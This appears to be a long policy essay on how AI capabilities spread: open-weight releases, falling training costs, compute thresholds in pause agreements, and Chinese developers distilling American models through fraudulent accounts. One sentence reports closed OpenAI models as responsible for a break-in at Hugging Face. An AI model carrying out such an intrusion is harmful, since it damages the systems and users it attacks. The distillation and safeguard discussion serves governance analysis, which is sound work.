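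Open releases could continue under the draft. The commerce ministry has proposed automatic licences for open source, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, though the details are unsettled. Exporters already have to register some transfers, including licences to use model weights abroad. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the proposal shows that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models. In July, the leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. By November, however, some of the companies were removing hacking abilities from new models.

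### The American dispute over restrictions

After K3's release, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weights models. On 24 July, 25 companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter against restrictions (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August, it had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. An association of nearly 200 start-ups also asked Washington not to block Chinese models, because they cost much less than American ones, according to a Chinese state newspaper (Tang, 2026, *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Sparks Alarm Among U.S. Firms*).

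The letter's signatories accept that a developer loses control of the weights it publishes and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they expect attackers to use advanced AI in any case, so they want defenders to have comparable models. They also think many outside researchers will find faults that one company would miss, and they object to concentrating power in a few companies, whose closed models would become "single points of failure".

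The break-in at Hugging Face gives this last argument some support because, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya observes, the models responsible were closed models belonging to OpenAI. But OpenAI could deactivate the model afterwards, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had held copies.

Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website three days after the letter appeared. He denied that his company had ever sought a ban and agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears it would help attackers more in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years. He wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says China would have to take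 part for this to work. thezvi goes further, arguing that nothing can make open weights safe at the frontier.

Even if all developers tested their models, they would still have to decide which results should prevent a release. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss before publishing it, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risks, and the company released the model. If developers judge each model only by the risk it adds to that of models already public, every release makes the next one easier to justify. Several developers could then gradually release a capability that none of them would have released in one step.

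### More misusers than new parties

Open weights increase the number of people who can misuse a model much faster than the number of parties an agreement needs. Suppose one holder of the weights in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, and holders act independently. With ten holders, the chance that at least one would attack is about 0.01 per cent. With 100,000 holders it is about 63 per cent, and with a million it is almost certain. A closed developer's customers may also want to misuse its model, but the developer can refuse them access or cut them off.

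An agreement to pause frontier development needs to include only those who could catch up with the frontier. A company running K3 on rented chips couldn't, and companies that adapt open models, such as Rakuten, rarely could. That could change if downloaded models became able to do most of the work of building their successors, as "Pacing the Frontier" warns they might, but anyone using them would still need enough compute to build those successors.

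Developers who adapt open models matter more to an agreement on safety standards, because their changes can undo safeguards that the original developer tested. An agreement that included everyone behind the 100,000 Qwen derivatives would be unworkable. A standard that covered only derivatives with dangerous capabilities would have far fewer parties, but someone would first have to identify those models.

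An agreement to withhold dangerous weights needs the developers able to publish them. In mid-2026 nearly all the companies publishing leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the Chinese government could probably have stopped most such releases by itself. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, has reportedly discussed helping American companies catch up with Chinese open models. If they do catch up, the American government's cooperation will matter more.

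These developers and governments would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. The Centre for Future Generations notes that DeepSeek had meanwhile published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a model could help someone make such weapons.

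## How does cheaper compute widen access, and what keeps the frontier expensive?

Capabilities would spread even if every developer kept its weights private, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Training a program to classify images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). But leading developers benefit from falling costs too, and they have increased their spending to train much larger models.

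### One improvement, two effects

Pilz and colleagues attribute falling costs to better algorithmic efficiency and better hardware. For the chips used in machine learning, the number of calculations per dollar had doubled about every two years. If a developer invests i dollars, the hardware function f_h converts the money into calculations and the algorithm function f_a converts the calculations into performance, p:

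p = f_a(f_h(i))

When either function improves, a developer can reach an old level of performance for less money. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because developers who could not afford that level before now can. A developer that spends as much as before gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. Both effects happen at once because they are two ways of using the same improvement.

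They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can train a model with some new capability. After one round of improvements the large investor can, after a second the company can, and after a third the individual can. By then the large investor has moved far beyond that capability, and the three still rank in the same order.

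The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer brings a useful improvement, and smaller developers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues think many uses of AI have a similar ceiling on useful performance.

Large investors can train the most capable models, so they will usually discover a dangerous capability some time before malicious or careless people can reproduce it. Pilz and colleagues call this delay the "critical period". They want governments to use it to make leading developers test for and report such capabilities, and to prepare defences. For example, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and a leading developer's model could find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Publishing the weights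 ends the critical period immediately. Otherwise, its length depends on how much less compute other developers have and how quickly efficiency improves.

### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes that paper as the canonical work on the subject. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian organisation whose researchers have proposed an international halt to advanced AI development.) The paper used data from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 64.

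In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about sixfold. They assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contained models of different sizes trained by the same method, so differences in capability within a family should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

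That figure is based on only twelve Llama models, and the rates for the separate families were 4, 5 and 20. The full range ran from 1, which would mean no improvement, to 50.

Later the same month, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated a much higher rate. Its author, Scher, took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index and measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

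Results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold, which led one reader to call the method unreliable. The reader also suspected that two inefficient early models had inflated the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

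These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, or how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. Later developers can train on the leader's outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the improvement in training methods at the frontier. Their 2024 paper also left out post-training, the later stages that produced the first reasoning models.

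The catch-up rate is the relevant one for followers, but it probably exaggerates how fast general ability spreads. Developers are more likely to have trained newer models for the tests in the index. Many newer models also use more compute when answering, which doesn't count as training compute.

Small developers may gain less than any of these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer (the design behind most current language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as compute increases. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ calculations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ calculations,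 and the paper extrapolates to 10²³.

Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains much of what researchers have credited to algorithms. Its author's best guess for the overall rate is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The evidence therefore supports a gain of several times a year, but not a precise figure.

### How long a smaller developer would need

Suppose a developer has one hundredth of the leader's compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the developer's compute stays the same, it can reproduce today's frontier model after

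t = ln 100 / ln g

years. If its compute also grows, g is multiplied by the yearly growth. The table gives the wait in years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute stays the same | Compute doubles every year | Compute grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Without any new chips, the developer would need between 20 months and a little over four years. If a government relied on the threefold estimate and the true rate was 16-fold, it could have less than half the time it expected for preparing defences against a capability that such a developer might misuse.

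The same calculation can be roughly checked against developers of open-weights models, many of whom have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. With their compute growing fivefold a year, they would be about ten months behind if efficiency rose threefold a year, eight months if it rose sixfold and six months if it rose 16-fold. Their measured lag is about four to seven months, which fits the faster rates best, but training for benchmarks could make the lag look shorter than it is.

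The formula also leaves out the cost of learning how to train the model. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A developer that can afford only the final run would have to get the method right with almost no experiments.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Governments often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers, because it is easier to measure than danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the proposals would prohibit training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations.

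Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ calculations today and an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴. The limit leaves a hundredfold safety margin, so the first column of the table applies here too. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could train an equally dangerous model within the limit after 4.2 years. If efficiency grows 16-fold each year, this would take 1.7 years.

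*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by MIRI researchers, would regulate groups of chips with the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s. To keep the original margin, the agreement would have to lower its limit every year and monitor ever smaller groups. If the group size had to shrink threefold a year, it would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years, or in one year if it had to shrink 16-fold.

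The MIRI researchers therefore propose restricting research that makes training more efficient, though they acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They fear sudden advances as well as steady ones, because the transformer alone may have saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, says that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

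A fixed compute threshold also becomes harder to administer as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ training calculations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Regulators would have more models to supervise, while dangerous models also became possible below the threshold.

Training compute also misses some ways of making a model more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, and that a developer can use distillation to stay below a threshold. None of the existing thresholds that *Beyond Training* examines covers the compute used to run a model. The paper still considers thresholds a useful first filter for identifying models that need testing, though they cannot guarantee that every model below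 them is safe.

### Why the frontier stays expensive

Leading developers' models have become more expensive to train despite efficiency gains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ calculations. Chips have improved too slowly to offset this growth. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

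Data centres cost even more. One that draws a gigawatt of power costs close to $40 billion, though a developer can use it for many training runs and to serve customers. Epoch AI describes American data centre construction as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, and expects the leading companies to soon have sites with millions of chips each.

Ownership of those chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The supply of new chips is concentrated too. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply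 chains, reports that one company provides about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, although this figure comes from a 2021 source. Three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need.

Concentrated ownership still leaves newcomers some access to chips, because cloud companies rent theirs out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably goes to work other than frontier AI. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had more than a million. The world has enough chips for several more developers of that size, if those developers could pay for the chips and persuade the owners to give up other uses.

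Secrecy also makes it more expensive to follow the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Followers now have to rediscover methods they could once have read about, or hire someone who knows them.

### A narrow top and a wider tier below

These opposing forces could leave a few very rich developers at the frontier while many more reach the level just below it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes such a scenario, comparing frontier models to luxury cars. In it, a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips remain scarce. The cost of matching the previous frontier falls from tens of millions of dollars towards a few million, because developers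 can start from open weights and use distillation.

The scenario's figures are projections, and its starting point is higher than other estimates, which put the cost of a frontier model in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It also assumes that compute for frontier runs grows 2.5-fold a year, half the recent rate. If fivefold growth continued and chip prices fell as the scenario assumes, a single run would cost about $300 billion in 2030. Spending on that scale seems unlikely, so growth in frontier compute will probably slow. The leaders would then lose one of their main advantages over followers.

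So far, the counts of developers support the second half of the case better than the first. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of developers within a year of the frontier rose from five to eleven. The number level with the best model stayed at one or two, so the small group at the top has not shrunk.

A small developer can become more dangerous even as it falls further behind the leader. Suppose it starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute. Each year its compute doubles, the leader's grows fivefold, and efficiency improves sixfold for both. After about 1.9 years, the small developer can reproduce today's frontier model, but the leader's compute advantage has grown from 100 times to about 550 times. If today's frontier model is already capable enough to cause serious harm, the small developer's copy is too, regardless of how far ahead the leader is.

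Rising costs at the frontier therefore help a pacing agreement, because they limit the number of developers close behind the leaders. They help less with an agreement to withhold dangerous models, because cheaper training lets more and more developers reach any fixed level of capability.

A long pause would weaken even the advantage for pacing. If the leaders stopped training larger models, the frontier would stop advancing, but other developers could still find cheaper ways to reach it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a coordinated pause probably works only while few developers have the dangerous capability, and that an extended one might require global oversight of compute. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, developers that began with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could reach the paused frontier within three years without buying another chip, so a pause that long would have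 to cover them too. This assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without new frontier models to learn from.

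## How much do followers depend on the leaders, and would they overtake if the leaders slowed?

If the leaders slowed down, a developer with its own methods and training data would carry on much as before, but one that learns from the leaders' models would run short of new things to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. If the comparison is right, the leaders could slow down without losing their lead.

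### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. The word originally meant training the student on the probability the teacher gave to each possible answer, but people now use it for almost any training on another model's outputs (Sokhansanj 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

Language models first learn to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which is called pre-training. In post-training, they imitate good solutions to problems and then practise through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a stronger model can help train a weaker one at each stage by writing new training text, supplying step-by-step reasoning to imitate, removing errors from a dataset,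 or grading the weaker model's attempts. Almost any program can check a sum, but grading an attempt to rewrite a large piece of software in another programming language takes a capable model.

The leaders have no better model to learn from, so they rely more and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model finds solutions by trial and error. According to Hindustan Times, reinforcement learning and related techniques now use more than half of American developers' compute, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. A follower can train on the solutions without repeating the search. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

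A student model usually learns only part of what its teacher can do, and smaller students learn less. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, while a student of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Followers that use distillation also still need chips. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that a student's abilities depend partly on the compute available to train it. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

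Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and they also distil one another's. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had done this to some extent with OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally do it. Distillation becomes adversarial when the teacher model's owner forbids it. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, describes the large Chinese campaigns as a breach of the American companies' terms of service. Sokhansanj doubts that American law would treat distillation as theft of trade secrets, though using false identities to get access could break computer-fraud law.

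### Other ways to follow

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, prefers the cycling term "drafting". A rider close behind the leader meets less wind and keeps up with less effort. Distillation is one of several ways of drafting.

Published ideas are the oldest way that followers learn from leaders. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed only part of how it worked. Sometimes a follower needs only proof that something can be done. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports a source's view that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

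Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and researchers at different companies talk to one another. Spies can steal a company's secrets or model weights. Developers that wait can also buy training materials more cheaply. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on. Months later, the sellers often offer the same materials to more buyers for far less, perhaps a tenth of the price.

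Some of these channels help the leaders too. Epoch AI notes that large companies read the academic literature, copy methods from open models and hire researchers from smaller rivals. A technique that everyone adopts does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because the weaker developer has much more to learn from the stronger one's model.

Some channels would also last longer than others. If the leaders stopped releasing models, followers would immediately have no new outputs to train on, but last year's datasets would keep getting cheaper, and followers would still have published ideas they had not yet tried.

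### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The most detailed public evidence about distillation comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they had focused on Claude's strongest abilities, including coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

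In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators, described in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic made a still larger one in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the main figures. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so the figures should not be added together.

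| When Anthropic reported it | Developer accused | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges, April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12 million attempts in 14 days in July |

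The September report named campaigns by seven Chinese developers in all, including Xiaomi, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Only one of the distillation cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and those of the Mythos class. The other developers were learning from weaker Anthropic models.

These attributions come from one company, Anthropic, which says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence from technical records. Those records are private, and Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Its claims have some outside support. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and in September American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically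 mined American models since 2024.

Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Chinese commentary has since gone further, calling bans on distillation an unfair trading practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

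### How many months copying is worth

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the followers gained from them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to express the gain in months. As ChinaTalk sets it out, the estimate has three steps:

1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
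2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The main evidence for this is DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models.

That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average in Epoch AI's measurements.

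The second step depends heavily on how fast training becomes more efficient. The previous section's formula for smaller developers gives a similar answer, about 12 months, if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth about ten months, and if it grows 16-fold, less than eight. The fastest rate leaves hardly anything for distillation to explain, but it already includes some of what later developers gained by copying.

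The third step implies that distillation is worth about as much as a fourfold increase in compute, since two fourfold increases make a sixteenfold one. This fits Epoch AI's tentative guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. The two estimates are not independent, though, because Epoch AI also relies on the R1 experiments. Its other evidence is imprecise. For example, the American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods behind that result.

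The close match between the remaining 6.5 months and the measured lag is weaker support than it looks, because errors in the steps could cancel out. ChinaTalk thinks the leaders' unreleased models add about two months to the true lag. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and their shortage of compute accounts for 13, then copying recovers only about four. But ChinaTalk also suspects that all the forms of drafting together recover more than 6.5 months. Both can be right only if Chinese developers would be more than 15 months behind on their own, and ChinaTalk's own estimate is 13 to 14 months.

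Other estimates are similar but no more certain. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in November 2025, estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years.

### Doubts about distillation

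Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, argues that distillation mainly makes up for a shortage of good data. China has few companies that pay experts to write and check training examples, as Scale AI and others do in the United States. Start-ups such as Moonshot therefore use distillation instead, while developers inside large companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi can use data from the rest of the business. If the leaders cut off distillation, the start-ups would be set back until someone built a Chinese data industry, which the author considers much easier than making advanced chips.

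Anthropic had accused only start-ups when the author cited this as evidence, but it has since attributed its largest case to Alibaba and another to Xiaomi. If those attributions are correct, companies with plenty of their own data still found Claude's outputs worth collecting. This doesn't affect the point about a domestic data industry, which matters more in a long slowdown than in a short one.

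Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers even though Anthropic had traced only 150,000 exchanges to it in February, compared with 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek's larger volume in July weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because the company was already strong before then. The argument is also limited because Anthropic sees only the use of its own service, and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models.

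CNAS considers distillation a serious threat but concedes that nobody can measure its effect directly. A proper test would require training a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, but that may be because those skills are easy to distil or because the developers chose to concentrate on them. CNAS therefore argues that capable firms in a fierce market would be unlikely to run such large distillation campaigns if they gained nothing from them. That is reasonable evidence that distillation saves them money, but not that it saves them half a year.

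A rough test of how much followers depend on distillation began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against it. Both now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If distillation keeps Chinese developers about six months closer to the leaders and the defences hold, the gap should grow noticeably during 2027. In November Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that it could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But the United States was tightening its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, so a wider gap would not show which measure had caused it.

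### If the leaders stopped

In December 2026, ChinaTalk concluded that American AI developers could slow down with less risk to the country's lead over China than most people think, and that the United States could therefore regulate them without first reaching an agreement with China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes a similar case based on China's dependence on American help.

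To see why dependence matters, suppose the leaders stop when a follower is seven months behind. Copying is worth 6.5 months to the follower, so it would be 13.5 months behind on its own. Its own efforts normally advance as fast as the leaders'. Copying can bring it level with the leaders but not ahead of them, because it cannot copy what nobody has built.

A follower whose progress did not depend on the leaders would overtake them after seven months. A follower that depends on copying may also catch up at about that time by learning all it can from the leaders' last models. To go further, it needs enough compute and good enough methods to advance unaided, which takes it 13.5 months. The table gives the same calculation for leaders who only halve their speed.

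| What the leaders do | Independent follower overtakes after | Follower that gains 6.5 months by copying overtakes after |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 7 months | 13.5 months |
| Continue at half speed | 14 months | 27 months |

After a one-year pause, the dependent follower would therefore be level with the leaders or slightly behind, and after an 18-month pause it would be 4.5 months ahead. Once level, it might pull ahead faster by using its improved model to speed up its own research. MiniMax already claims that one of its models assisted in its own training. But the follower could also progress more slowly than in this example, which assumes that its own efforts continue at full speed, because some of those efforts use ideas from the leaders that would stop arriving.

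### Limits on the leaders' inputs

ChinaTalk first considers a limit on American developers, such as a cap on their compute or a restriction on using AI to automate AI research. It expects this to erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it, mainly because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Losing a large share of their compute would therefore set developers back less than one might expect.

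By IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage is worth a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so the leaders lose about 3.25 months of lead each time they halve their compute. How much lead remains depends on whether copying lets followers recover a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the gap, which the estimate leaves open.

| Compute the leaders keep | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half the gap |
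|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

ChinaTalk's conclusion holds for a cut of a half under either assumption, but for a cut of three-quarters it holds only under the second. The second seems more plausible, since a follower that is already close has less left to copy. These are the leads after the change has taken full effect, and developers would take some months to feel it.

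The longer a cap on compute lasted, the more of their advantage the leaders would lose. If it froze their compute while Chinese compute doubled every year, their 16-fold advantage would disappear in four years. If Chinese compute grew fivefold every year, the advantage would disappear in less than two. A restriction on automated research could also set the leaders back more as time passed. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI was not yet speeding up the leaders' research enough to change the competition, but expected it to do so within a few years.

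### Later releases

In the second scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk notes that this isn't really pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. It says the delays would probably preserve the true gap in capabilities and might widen it.

Suppose the leaders wait an extra six months before releasing each model, and the follower starts seven months behind. If the follower needs released models to learn from and loses the full six months, it ends up about 13 months behind the leaders' internal models but still seven months behind their released ones. If it doesn't need them, it stays seven months behind the internal models, and the public gap shrinks to one month. The leaders keep their lead in both cases, but in the second, a government that watched only public benchmarks might wrongly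 conclude that the policy was failing.

The leaders would lose sales during a delay. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would not necessarily gain the revenue, but many customers tried open-weight models while Fable 5 was unavailable. A delay also makes theft more attractive, because nobody can buy the most valuable models. If spies stole a model that a company was still testing, the delay would slow only the followers that had no spies.

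### What could go wrong

Followers can innovate. DeepSeek, for example, has developed compute-saving methods that others have adopted. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect developers short of compute to find improvements faster than those with more, which can run more experiments and pay more for staff. But if the leaders stopped, a follower could overtake them even if it innovated more slowly than they had. The reasoning behind IFP's estimate shows how much Chinese developers gain from copying while copying is easy and the leaders are still advancing. It is weaker evidence of what they would do in two years with nothing new to copy.

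Some followers already want to depend less on copying the leaders' models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade his company's AI division to distil outside models. AI Under Heaven reports two explanations: fear of the White House, and a belief that copying Claude would at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap, not get ahead. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation it would "forever be a follower".

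Weak defences against distillation threaten a delay in releasing models more than a full stop in development. If the leaders have stopped, better copying only lets a follower catch up sooner. A release delay protects the lead only while followers cannot access the unreleased models. Defences may also work least well for coding, the skill most useful for building the next model. Hiding a model's reasoning protects it when the reasoning is the valuable part, but finished code is useful by itself, and a developer can check it by running tests.

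Compute may be the weakest point in the calculation, which starts from a 16-fold American advantage, much of which rests on export controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese chips alone would therefore not close the gap soon, but American chips could. If American developers had to cut their compute, chipmakers and cloud companies would look for other customers. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations. A cap on American developers would therefore need strict controls on where the unused chips went. If Chinese developers received enough of them to reduce the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, the Americans would lose as many months of their lead as if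 they had given up three-quarters of their own compute.

The argument also fits Chinese developers much better than other followers. Google, Meta and xAI were about eight months behind in August 2026, but none of them was short of compute as Moonshot is. If only Anthropic and OpenAI paused voluntarily, these three companies could catch up and pass them largely with their own resources. ChinaTalk's scenarios avoid this problem because they involve American regulation, which would bind all five companies.

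### Slowing developers who never signed

Under the rule given earlier, a pause has to include every developer whose lag is shorter than the pause. If followers depend on the leaders, it only has to include those that could overtake on their own before it ends. The follower in the example would need 13.5 months to do that instead of seven, so an American pause of one year might hold without China, but a two-year pause would not.

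The effect can also reach developers further behind. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can distil freely from that developer's models. If a slowdown at the San Francisco labs delayed Moonshot's next model, everyone waiting to download that model would be delayed too.

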